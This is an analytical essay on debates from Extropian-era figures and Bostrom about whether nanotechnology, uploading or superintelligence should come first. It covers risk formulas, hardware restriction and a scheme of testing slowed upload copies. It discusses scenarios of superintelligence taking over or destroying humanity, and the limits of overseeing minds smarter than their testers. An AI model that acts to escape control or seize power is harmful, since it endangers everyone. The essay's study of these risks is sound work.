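Safety researchers would have faster computers as well, and could use them to run more tests or study the inside of a neural network. So Yudkowsky's statement that he could not see how nanotechnology would make friendly AI easier seems too strong. But the extra tests would help only if AI developers waited for the results.

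### Benford's resistance

The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford doubted that any runaway process could go on for long. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly. Glitches and failures of power or supplies would interrupt those racing ahead, who would also have to protect themselves from everyone they had angered. They would still have to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power.

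Benford gave no equation, but a simple one shows what resistance can do. Let x be the level of intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dx/dt = x².

Then x becomes infinite at time 1. Adding a resistive term gives

dx/dt = x² − cx³,

and now growth stops at x = 1/c. If c is a tenth, intelligence levels off at ten times its starting value. If c is a millionth, it levels off at a million times, and it passes half a million only about a thousandth of a percent later than it would have with no resistance at all. Resistance can always remove the infinity, but people would be safe only if there were enough of it at an early stage.

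Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite. He said there might be problems nobody had guessed, but that some barriers people regard as immovable might be misconceptions. He disagreed with Benford only about dependence on other people, because he thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and not especially need the humans who had stayed behind.

How soon superintelligence could arrive depends on what factories already exist. Max More, who expected a surge rather than a singularity, noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to show a clear gain in productivity. He also argued that physical construction would be slow, but he assumed that "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" had not come first.

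Suppose a project needs four years of thinking and six years of building and testing. A mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in two minutes, but the project still takes six years. If nanotechnology also makes the building and testing a thousand times faster, the whole project takes just over two days. Some work would still be slow. A reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked whether faster thinkers would get results from the Large Hadron Collider any sooner, and they mostly would not if the experiment has to collect data for years.

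Yudkowsky similarly argued in that essay that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because its power depends on a supply chain of chip factories. A nanofactory with a library of designs might be enough to do so, since it can make more of itself. Today, a laboratory that improves a chip by 50% has to wait for a new production line. If nanotechnology could rebuild everything at once, the same improvement might set off a military crisis that day.

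A fast manufacturing base therefore weakens one of the few natural limits on a new superintelligence. This matters less if a superintelligence could quickly develop nanotechnology for itself. Yudkowsky imagined one doing so within about a week of being able to work out how proteins fold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes some of the steps. The AI first improves itself on existing hardware, then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories.

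If that is realistic, already having nanotechnology would save the AI only about a week. If More is right about how slowly physical work goes, nanotechnology could save the AI years or decades. So the people who most expect ordinary obstacles to slow an explosion have the most reason to worry about building assemblers first.

Yudkowsky presented the one-week estimate as his own speculation. AI programs have predicted the shapes of most proteins well since 2020, but nobody has built an assembler. This is only weak evidence against him, because his imagined AI, unlike those programs, could plan the remaining steps. But it suggests that most of the work is in those steps.

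### Restricting the hardware

An owner of nanotechnology might try to keep its benefits while withholding the computers it makes possible. On 12 July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation would look "a lot worse" if governments classified nanocomputers as military material, so that AI researchers, and specifically his own Singularity Institute, could not get them. He thought it would be worse still if nanotechnology arrived within five years and nobody had the source code for a brute-force AI ready, although people might still manage some crude biological enhancement of intelligence.

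He didn't explain this judgement in the message, but it follows from his beliefs at the time. He thought that a world with nanotechnology would soon end in death or a singularity, and that a superintelligence would probably be good. Restricting nanocomputers would leave the weapons in place and delay the superintelligence, which he saw as the way out. By 2006 he had come to regard extra computing power as a danger in itself, which is a reason to favour the same restriction.

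Restricting AI researchers outside government would not be enough, though. The armed forces would have the world's fastest computers and would worry about rivals. Unless the government also stopped its own researchers from building AI with those computers, the explosion might begin in a military laboratory.

It would also be hard to enforce. Advanced computer chips come from a few very expensive factories, and for years the Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Governments can control something that so few companies make. An unrestricted assembler could build both nanocomputers and more assemblers, so a single stolen one might be enough to defeat the controls. Drexler's limited assemblers would help if designers could make them incapable of building computers.

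Not developing assemblers at all would be simpler. In an online discussion in 2025, one participant compared this to not advancing the factories that make computer chips, since either would limit the computing power available for AI. The participant thought it would be useful only if a superintelligence needs much more computing power than people now have and better software alone can't set off an explosion. Early human-level AIs might also see the danger and want to prevent too fast a takeoff.

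This reverses the original proposal, in which assemblers would give somebody the power to slow AI. Here, the lack of assemblers slows it. This approach needs no dominant power or global search for secret projects, at least while assemblers remain very hard to build. Another participant feared that AI tools were making assemblers more feasible.

### How much does computing power matter?

AI has now had several decades of faster hardware, which allows a rough test of Bostrom's guess of "a few years". The American supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain. That year, a commenter on *Total Nano Domination* said the remaining problem was software. Another American supercomputer, Summit, passed Bostrom's higher estimate in 2018. Eight years later, in 2026, Damon Binder judged that AI systems were still not close to doing all the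 work that humans do.

The test is not quite fair to Bostrom, because governments had few such machines and used them mainly for weapons research and other science, whereas assemblers would have put one on every researcher's desk. He was also right about the method. Neural networks were decades old when researchers began to get striking results around 2012 by training them on graphics processors and much larger sets of examples. Most of the famous systems since have used the same approach with far more computing power.

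Better methods have mattered too. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 measurements of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. They also found that growth in computing power contributed even more to performance gains than better methods did.

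A leading AI chip of the early 2020s could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a millionth of what Drexler's cube could do. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings. At eight months per doubling, better methods would take over thirteen years to match this gain from nanocomputers. Across the likely range of doubling times, they would take eight to twenty-three years. This estimate assumes that the old trends continue far beyond the hardware on which they were measured, and that there is enough data to train on.

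Hardware and methods are also harder to separate than this calculation suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time to measure how much each helped. The improvements they tested, together with others from the literature, made training less than a hundred times more efficient, although earlier work had estimated the total gain at 22,000 times. Most of the missing gain came from methods that help more as models get larger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So a researcher with little computing power would have gained much less from the same discoveries, and might not have noticed how good they were.

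If that is right, withholding hardware also slows the discovery of better methods, and supplying nanocomputers speeds it up. Neither result settles whether enough intelligence could make up for a shortage of hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Researchers' work could readily replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models. Data from so few companies can't show which version is correct.

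Whether restricting hardware would help depends on the version. In the first, millions of automated researchers could set off an intelligence explosion on existing computers, so keeping nanocomputers from them would achieve little. In the second, the automated researchers would soon run short of machines for their experiments, and nanocomputers would be about the most dangerous thing anyone could give them. Binder reports that researchers at leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, which suggests that it will soon become clear which version is right.

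Nanocomputers don't delay superintelligence in either version. Bostrom was probably too confident about how quickly powerful hardware would produce a superintelligence, but the evidence since 1998 strongly supports his view that such hardware would help. An owner of assemblers who wanted to use them to hold back AI would therefore first have to limit its own use of them.

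## Would nanotechnology first have been the safer order?

Even if the owners of the first assemblers could keep control of them, withhold the computers that assemblers make possible, and hold AI back for decades, the world would still have to survive those decades with nanotechnology. In 1999, Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Bostrom came to prefer the same order after a more careful argument. Whether they were right depends on how dangerous each technology is and how much safer a delay would make superintelligence.

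### Yudkowsky's hurry

Yudkowsky did not think he could usefully slow nanotechnology down. In a message that Brown quoted in late 1998, he wrote that trying "just puts it in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's". He thought AI was comparatively easy to speed up. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky chose these dates because he expected nanotechnology at about that time, not because he thought they were the likeliest.

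He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology he gave a 65% chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015, a 95% chance between 2002 and 2020, and even odds by 2012. After some laboratory results and large new investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. His date for AI was 2020, so without a special effort AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology.

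In a message that den Otter answered on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, "probably less". He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. His earliest date for such a war was 2003, and his most optimistic date for his own AI project, Elisson, was 2006.

Later that day, Yudkowsky called how the "Powers" (the list's name for superintelligences) would treat us "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still thought that being treated well by them was ten times as likely as all the other happy outcomes combined, even after allowing for what would have to happen first. If the total chance of a happy outcome was 30%, good treatment by the Powers would account for about 27 percentage points, and AI would have to come first about 55% of the time. Yudkowsky didn't do this calculation, and 55% seems high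 for someone who expected the war at least five years before the AI.

Den Otter disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and compared a superintelligence to a god facing monkeys with fancy toys. He wanted to delay the singularity by almost any means until he could become superintelligent himself, and to wait somewhere safe, such as Mars. Yudkowsky replied that a Mars colony was impractical and that delay greatly increased the chance of a deadly war. He argued that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, but that there was no chance runaway replicators would leave people alive.

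Brown thought both dangers were small. He gave humanity a very good chance of surviving without an early seed AI, because change would then be gradual enough for people to cope. He also doubted that a superintelligence would harm anyone, because if it could improve itself very quickly, it would soon move on to something more exotic than nanotechnology and have no interest in our atoms. Bostrom asked why it wouldn't want them if having them left it better off. Brown still wanted to hurry, because people would keep dying until somebody achieved practical immortality.

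### Yudkowsky's plan for losing the race

*The Plan to Singularity* also covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky wanted to get through the period between nanotechnology and superintelligence as fast as possible, and to make sure somebody survived it. He did not propose using nanotechnology to hold AI back.

He suggested survival stations, probably in space, to keep the species alive. They would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a reasonably large society, stay out of the line of fire, and be ready before military nanotechnology arrived. Engineers could do much of the design in advance, and he thought even a paper on what a station would need was worth funding. He expected someone to write an AI eventually, as long as intelligent life survived somewhere in the solar system.

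He thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI that nobody could run until nanocomputers existed. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching many more possibilities, as IBM's Deep Blue did when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nanocomputers were likely to be among the first products of nanotechnology, so a finished design could reduce the gap between nanotechnology and the singularity to little more than the time needed to build them. He hoped Zyvex would make nanocomputers available to fellow transhumanists.

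Yudkowsky also considered whether the prospect of nanotechnology alone might start a nuclear war. He thought humanity would probably survive one, perhaps in Australia, and would face much the same situation ten to fifty years later. He suggested storing knowledge of AI and computer hardware where it could survive the war, so that AI would have a better chance in the next race.

Fifty extra years would have been a very long delay, though nobody would choose to get it this way. In 1999 Yudkowsky saw time mainly as a period in which people could destroy themselves, and he did not suggest that the survivors might use the extra years to find out how to make AI safe.

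### Bostrom on the order of arrival

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could destroy all intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it can achieve. He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct roughly by probability, mainly as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an accident with nanotechnology sixth. His example of bad programming was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator to do it.

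He ranked misuse of nanotechnology so high because, like Yudkowsky, he expected dangerous replicators to be developed before any worldwide defence against them. He also thought governments could find nanotechnology harder to regulate than nuclear weapons.

Bostrom argued that superintelligence would help reduce the dangers of nanotechnology. It could advise people on policy, and by speeding up nanotechnology it would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence, which people would eventually have to face.

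Bostrom returned to the argument in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). People would face the risks of both technologies if nanotechnology came first, but only those of superintelligence if superintelligence came first and went well. This could be a reason to hurry superintelligence even if it is the more dangerous of the two. But Bostrom pointed out that the argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it. If the danger falls over time, waiting might be better.

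The book also distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time spent in some condition, from step risks, which come from making a transition and end once it is over. Asteroids pose a state risk because the longer people live without a defence against them, the more likely one is to hit. The size of a step risk need not depend on how long the transition takes, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom treated the creation of superintelligence mainly as a step risk. A world with nanotechnology weapons but no adequate defence faces a state risk, and using nanotechnology to delay superintelligence would keep the world in that state for longer.

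His general advice was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. This is easy to apply to a new weapon and its antidote. Superintelligence and nanotechnology are harder to classify because each is dangerous and each might also protect people from the other, so applying the principle to them still requires comparing the risks.

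### Comparing the two orders

The comparison needs four probabilities. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology ruins the future if it comes first, and n′ the chance that it does so after a superintelligence has arrived and gone well. Let a be the chance that superintelligence ruins the future if people build it now, and a′ the chance if they build it after the delay. Nanotechnology first is safer only if

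(1 − n)(1 − a′) > (1 − a)(1 − n′).

The left side is the chance of surviving nanotechnology and then superintelligence, and the right side is the chance of surviving them in the opposite order.

Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first (a) and a 20% chance if it comes after nanotechnology (a′), while nanotechnology has a 2% chance if it comes after superintelligence (n′). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Developing superintelligence first then gives a 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6% chance of a good outcome. Developing nanotechnology first gives a 0.80 × (1 − n) chance, where n is the risk of a catastrophe from nanotechnology if it comes first. That is higher only if n is below about 14%.

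The result depends heavily on a′. The next table keeps a at 30% and n′ at 2%.

| Risk from superintelligence after the delay (a′) | Nanotechnology first is safer only if n is below |
|---|---|
| 35% | never safer |
| 30% | 2% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 0% | 31% |

If the delay doesn't make superintelligence any safer, developing nanotechnology first is better only if nanotechnology is less dangerous without a superintelligence to help, which is unlikely. Even if the delay removed all the danger from superintelligence, developing nanotechnology first would still be worse if n were above 31%.

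Yudkowsky's 1999 odds are well past that point. With a at 50% and n′ at zero, developing superintelligence first gives an even chance of survival. Yudkowsky also believed that nanotechnology was more likely than not to destroy the world. If he was right, developing nanotechnology first gives less than an even chance even when a′ is zero, so no amount of safety research during the delay could make that order safer. Bostrom's 2002 ranking also supports developing superintelligence first, but more weakly, because he gave no numbers.

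A narrow definition of n would make developing nanotechnology first look safer than it is. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes a permanent loss of potential, so a government that used nanotechnology to hold back AI and then ruled badly forever would also count as a disaster. But the formula leaves out Brown's reason for haste. More than fifty million people were dying each year at the time, and anyone who expected superintelligence to cure ageing would have to count those deaths against a delay.

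### How long should a delay last?

The formula treats n as fixed, but n grows with the length of the delay if nanotechnology is a state risk. Suppose that safety research halves the risk from superintelligence every twenty years, starting from 30%, and that nanotechnology adds a constant risk each year until a superintelligence arrives. Suppose also that a superintelligence that goes well ends the risk from nanotechnology.

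| Length of delay | Risk from superintelligence at the end | Chance of a good outcome if nanotechnology adds 1% a year | Chance if it adds 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 years | 21% | 71% | 77% |
| 20 years | 15% | 70% | 82% |
| 40 years | 7.5% | 62% | 85% |

If the yearly risk is 1%, the best delay is about eight years and gains barely one percentage point. If the risk is 0.2%, a delay of several decades is well worth having. These figures are illustrative too, but even 1% a year is far below what Yudkowsky feared. The case for developing nanotechnology first therefore depends on whether it would soon become about as safe as the rest of modern life.

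The danger would probably vary from year to year. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected the means of attack to arrive before defences, which would put much of the danger near the start. In that case a very short delay would not be worthwhile, because people would live through the most dangerous years and gain little safety research. Once they had survived those years and had working defences, each further year of waiting would add less danger.

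Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development* applies a similar calculation to a survey. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, including five percentage points from advanced AI. The calculation spreads the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumes that safe AI would make the remaining risk negligible. Getting AI ten years sooner would then avoid 1.65 points of other risk, making people safer overall unless the hurry raised the risk from AI by about a third, from 5% to 6.65%.

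Open Philanthropy gave an example in which twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Each year of delay would then remove 0.125 percentage points of AI risk but add 0.16 percentage points of other risk, so hurrying would be slightly safer. If fifteen years of research were enough, delay would be safer. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's numbers and concluded that the overall effect of faster AI was unclear.

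The other risks in the survey also included more than nanotechnology. Hurrying AI does not reduce the risk from a technology that would have come after AI anyway. In Open Philanthropy's example, AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, so bringing AI forward would not change the risk from such manufacturing.

### What would people have to do with the time?

Delay makes superintelligence safer only if the outcome depends on what its builders do. In March 1999, Yudkowsky doubted that it did. He told another list member that neither of them would do anything irrevocable unless they were superintelligent enough to reach the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". Yudkowsky recognised that other people had to consider whether superintelligences might remain sensitive to their initial conditions. If they don't remain sensitive, his coin has the same odds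 in 2005 as in 2050, and a′ equals a.

If the starting conditions do matter, somebody has to work out what goal a superintelligence should have, how to give it that goal, and how to check that this worked. They could do some of this on paper, but safety researchers today learn a great deal from experiments on real AI systems, and nobody in 1999 had anything similar to study. A government that stopped all AI research would also stop those experiments. It would do better to allow work on weaker systems but prevent anyone from building stronger ones, which is harder to enforce. Open Philanthropy likewise notes that preparation may be more useful when AI is further along, and that extra years may bring diminishing returns.

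The world also had a long delay that nobody had to impose. Good raised the problem of control in 1965, yet very few people did any technical work on it in the next 35 years. Researchers had plenty of time but little money or reason to believe the problem was urgent. If a power held AI back for twenty years, people might neglect the problem for a different reason if they concluded that the power had already dealt with the danger.

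The builders would also have to use what they learned. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people might choose to restrict or slow AI even if they could produce an intelligence explosion. Shulman (2011) discusses this suggestion and points out that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so an arms race could push states to speed up instead. It would be hard to persuade states to slow down if they had spent the delay in an arms race over nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy observes that developers seem more likely to put safety first when international relations are stable and peaceful.

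So a′ could be higher than a. Besides the hostility, the world would have much faster computers, which make a sudden takeoff more likely. The fifth premise requires safety research to outweigh both effects. If safety research wouldn't outweigh them, Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence first is at its strongest.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky later gave up the belief that had made delay look useless. In a message on 29 December 2004, he said he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). In a summary of his views on Econlib (2016), he described unfriendly AI as a critical problem because a general AI is "not automatically nice". He thought a rapid gain in capability was more plausible than not, but said that people could deliberately try to prevent it and might succeed. He had not allowed for that possibility in 1998, when he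 compared the singularity to an unstoppable truck.

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reports that Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003 and now thinks misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone. In 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems.

With Yudkowsky's newer beliefs, the same formula gives the opposite answer. If superintelligence built now has a 99% chance of ending in disaster, a delay would reduce this to 95%, and n′ is still 2%, the break-even point is about 80%. Nanotechnology first would then be safer even if it had a 75% chance of destroying the world. Yudkowsky has not published this calculation, and it does not show whether nanotechnology could provide the delay. But it does show that he could reverse his view of haste while still fearing nanotechnology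 as much as before.

His own history is also decent evidence that time can help. If he had built a seed AI on the schedule he wanted in 1999, he would have started it believing that it had even odds of being kind and that he couldn't do much to improve them. The project took longer than he hoped, and within a few years he had decided that making an AI friendly was a hard problem that its builders had to solve first.

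### How the forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky's 95% range for nanotechnology ended in 2020, and no one had built an assembler by then. Nor had anyone fought a war with nanotechnology by 2015. His AI predictions were also wrong. Garfinkel recounts that in 2001 Yudkowsky apparently still expected his small team to have an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admits that he deliberately chose examples of bad predictions, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he finished the essay predicting nanotechnology by 2010. In October 2000, another list member had already called it foolish to say that an intelligence explosion would happen before any given date, writing that it might happen by 2020 or in 2520.

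These failures undermine the case for hurrying, but they don't show that nanotechnology would be safe, because n is the risk once somebody has it. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a coin flip on superintelligence because he thought the alternative was a nanotechnology war within about fifteen years. If he had persuaded the world to rush and it had succeeded, people would have taken that gamble to escape a weapon that still doesn't exist in 2026.

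Superintelligence now seems likely to come first, whether or not that is the safer order, so n′ is the more important of the two nanotechnology risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to shorten the period between the first nanotechnology weapons and a defence against them, and it might if it were working for everyone. If several rival governments each had a superintelligence, they could all get the weapons at about the same time, and 2% would probably be too low an estimate of n′.

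## Would uploading or enhancing people work better?

Nanotechnology would give people stronger tools but leave their minds as they were. Some members of the Extropians list preferred a technology that would improve people's minds too. If people could upload themselves or become more intelligent before anyone built a superintelligent AI, they would not be as far behind it. Uploading would also transform production, because an employer who can copy a skilled worker doesn't have to train another.

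### Den Otter's plan

In July 1999, den Otter called Yudkowsky's plan to build a seed AI "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He wanted a group to develop uploading and then upload all its members at the same time, so that nobody could become superintelligent ahead of the others. Yudkowsky answered on 23 July that he had described trying to stop or slow the singularity in almost the same words.

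The plan depends on somebody holding AI back until uploading works. Yudkowsky's figure of 40 years was the time until the average person could upload. Den Otter replied that 20 would be enough, because the singularity would follow the first uploads in 2040. This is a fair correction, but the wait is 20 years shorter because it leaves out the average person. Den Otter wrote mainly about the survival of the people in the group. When Yudkowsky later described them as planning to upload and then erase the rest of humanity, den Otter replied that this was "optional". Few people would want such a group to control the intelligence explosion.

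### Who would go first?

Yudkowsky thought the first people to upload would be something like "suicide volunteers", since a rough scan that destroys the brain would probably work before a perfect one that leaves it intact. Den Otter proposed starting with animals of increasing complexity, then moving to humans, preferably ones who did not grasp the full potential of being uploaded. Yudkowsky asked whether he was planning to grab derelicts off the street. On 1 August, den Otter replied that serious gamers would line up for it, and that a procedure that works on an ape will most likely work on a human. He added that the risk would be even smaller if the procedure left the brain intact and people could switch back.

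Den Otter has a partial answer, because animal tests would catch the worst failures. But an uploaded ape couldn't tell researchers whether its memories were complete. Den Otter also made the problem harder by rejecting scans, because he thought a copy of him would not be him. He wanted a gradual transfer instead, which he later described as "just fancy neurosurgery" using brain implants and powerful but unintelligent computers.

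Yudkowsky's better objection was that an uploaded person is still only a person until somebody upgrades them, and nobody can test that upgrade on a dog. Den Otter suggested that an upload could run copies of itself very slowly, try different settings on them, adopt the settings that worked and repeat. This reverses Vinge's story of the fast-thinking prisoner, because the tester thinks faster than the copy. A copy running at a thousandth of the tester's speed gets less than nine hours of thought for every year the tester spends examining it.

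This is a good precaution against a copy that goes wrong in an obvious way, but a weaker one against a copy that thinks better than its tester. Small mistakes could also build up over many rounds, because each tester is the product of the round before. Yudkowsky pointed out that some people with damage to the right side of the brain can't move their left arm, don't know it, and get angry when told. An upload that damaged its own judgement might be equally unaware. He also asked whether the copies would mind being killed. Den Otter thought it might be possible to remove their free will, but copies without it would be a poor guide to how a whole mind would behave after the same upgrade.

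### Would uploading be ready in time?

Yudkowsky argued that if opponents of technology turned against AI, they would damage uploading even more, because it is "a lot harder to run an uploading project using PGP", an encryption program. When den Otter asked why, Yudkowsky answered that uploading without nanotechnology needs a laboratory too big to hide. In March 1999, Yudkowsky had predicted that a huge organisation would be the first to upload anyone, and that if den Otter somehow got rich enough to do it alone, someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories".

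Yudkowsky was probably right that a small private group couldn't develop uploading in secret. But that helps a government that wants to control uploading, since it could find the laboratories and license them, though it would still have to find the AI projects.

They also disagreed about dates. Yudkowsky took his date of 2040 from an article by Ralph Merkle, which he remembered as predicting that an effort like the Manhattan Project could upload one person by then. Den Otter couldn't find that prediction in the article. He found a forecast that the technology of the next 10 to 20 years and a budget of about a billion dollars would be enough to determine the structure of the human brain. Merkle had not allowed for nanotechnology, so den Otter argued that assemblers in 2015 could make full uploading feasible in 2020.

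Yudkowsky's own timetable, which put uploading four years after the first assembler, supports den Otter. But den Otter did not show that uploading would come before AI, because nanocomputers would make AI arrive sooner too. In March 2000, Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology able to communicate with nerve cells would be considerably more advanced than the kind needed for a war. Den Otter called Merkle's forecast conservative, but it was far too early. Merkle wrote the article in 1989, so the 20 years he forecast ended in 2009.

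### A thousand uploads or one superintelligence

The debate stopped in August 1999 and resumed the following March, when Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, proposed an AI he called a Sysop. It would work like a computer's operating system, letting everyone do as they liked unless they tried to harm someone else. He thought a seed AI with these instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015, but uploading a thousand people at once was not.

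On 14 March, Yudkowsky estimated that the Sysop had at least a 30% chance of working, and that any given person who uploaded without a Sysop had at most a 0.1% chance of surviving. He told the list that these two numbers settled the matter. When Den Otter asked where they came from, Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air", though he later defended a range of 10 to 70%. He got the 0.1% by assuming that a thousand uploads would fight until only one was left.

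Den Otter thought they would more likely make a deal, each deterring the others as the nuclear powers do, and he put an upload's chances at 10 to 70% as well. Yudkowsky replied that such a balance might be stable once it existed, and gave that a probability of 20 to 40%. But he didn't believe the group could get there. If p is the chance that the uploads keep the peace and q is the chance that they all reach superintelligence together, each member of a group of a thousand survives with probability

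q × (p + (1 − p)/1000).

With p at 30%, this is almost exactly 30% of q. The 0.1% figure therefore follows only if peace is impossible, and Yudkowsky no longer claimed that it was.

Yudkowsky thought q was close to zero, because a mind that improves itself also gets better at improving itself. Suppose two uploads start at levels 1 and 1.01. If each improves in proportion to its level, the leader stays 1% ahead. If each improves in proportion to the square of its level, the leader reaches 1,000 when the other has reached only 92. In the second case, the group would have to keep its members within a tiny fraction of a percent of each other. Den Otter had already admitted that sooner or later it would be "every upload for himself". He had also told Max More, who rejected total control even for himself, that any superintelligence would want total control. If he was right, the members of his group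 had little reason to trust each other.

On 24 March, den Otter conceded that Yudkowsky's approach would make sense as a last desperate effort if nanotechnology was fairly easy and quickly became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier than upgrading humans. Yudkowsky replied that this was the case. He has turned out to be right about AI but wrong about nanotechnology.

### Enhancing people without uploading them

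Other members wanted to raise the intelligence of living people, which the list called intelligence amplification (IA). Yudkowsky (1999), in *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)*, thought that in strictly technological terms this was probably the easiest way to start a singularity. The brain is resilient, and he believed its existing parts only needed rearranging. A project might cost a few million dollars if its organisers were willing to "take casualties", but it would be extremely illegal. He offered brain scans, genes and advice to anyone who wanted to try, including people whose ethics he strongly opposed, because he thought the technology mattered more than who had it.

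Enhancement does not restrain AI developers. Smarter people might make AI safer, but they might also build it sooner, and Yudkowsky expected those who worked on enhancement to end up devoting their lives to AI. Enhancement is also slow, because a child with genes chosen for intelligence would need about twenty years to grow up and train as a researcher. In recent years Yudkowsky has come to favour raising human intelligence during a worldwide halt to AI, but governments would have to impose the halt by other means.

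### An economy of copies

Uploading would have much larger effects on the economy, and Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, was among the first to work them out. If an upload cost $1,000 a year to run and could do a job paying $50,000, anyone with a suitable upload would profit by copying it. The copies would compete for work until the wage fell close to $1,000, which is too little for a human to live on. Hanson still expected total wealth to rise, because the economy would have far more workers. He thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to try to delay them.

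Copying could also change what uploads want. Hanson argued that fast, cheap replication might make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Uploads who were willing to copy themselves many times and work hard for little pay would soon outnumber the rest, and most uploads would then value life even when it was hard or short. A government that began with carefully chosen, kind people could still end up with a population that had different values, unless it controlled the copying.

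In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described such a society in detail, using "em" for an emulated person. He expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive humans, and a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as we do. He thought the economy might double every month or so, and the whole era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

Hanson based the growth rate partly on history. The world economy doubled about once every thousand years under farming and about once every fifteen years under industry, nearly seventy times as fast. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to less than three months. But two growth rates are weak evidence for a third, and Binder's calculation for an economy staffed by robots gave a doubling time of about a year. Over two years, the economy would become 17 million times as large if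 it doubled every month, but four times as large if it doubled every year. If Binder's figure is closer, the ems would spend much of their time waiting for factories.

### Why fast minds run short of calendar time

Two years is a long time for an em. The table shows how much an em could experience in a two-year era, and how soon ems could finish safety research that would take ordinary people twenty years of thought.

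| Speed of thought | Experience during a two-year era | Calendar time for twenty years of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 years | 20 years |
| 10 times human | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times human | 2,000 years | 1 week |
| 1,000,000 times human | 2 million years | 10 minutes |

At a thousand times human speed, ems could do a lot of safety research before the em era ended. But ems trying to build a superintelligence would think just as fast. If designing one takes twenty years of thought, they could finish in about a week. Uploading speeds up both kinds of work, so safety researchers gain nothing on their rivals unless they get more copies or more computers.

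Uploads preparing for superintelligence would gain something if AI developers had to wait longer for experiments and equipment than the uploads did. Theoretical work would then get ahead, because uploads could think for decades between experiments. They might therefore prepare well, but ordinary people would have little say in how, because a parliament that needs six months to pass a law would seem to the uploads to take five hundred years.

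### Two dangers in place of one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether people should promote brain emulation in the hope of making AI safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of that part of the book, lists three possible advantages and his doubts about each. People understand human minds better than they understand an AI, but they would know much less about modified emulations. Emulations might inherit human values, but humans are often not very nice, and a copy good enough to do a job might not preserve the person's character. The takeoff might be slower, but that isn't certain, and a slow takeoff makes it more likely that several rival powers will emerge.

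His main objection is that emulation would probably not be the last step. Researchers who learn how the brain works may use some of its tricks in a new AI before they can copy a whole brain. This "neuromorphic" AI might be more dangerous than one designed from first principles, because its builders could make it work without understanding it. Even if emulation comes first, people may still have to survive a second transition, from emulations to superintelligent AI.

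The second transition might be easier for people who had been through the first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. The project that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without interference. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the danger of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second is included.

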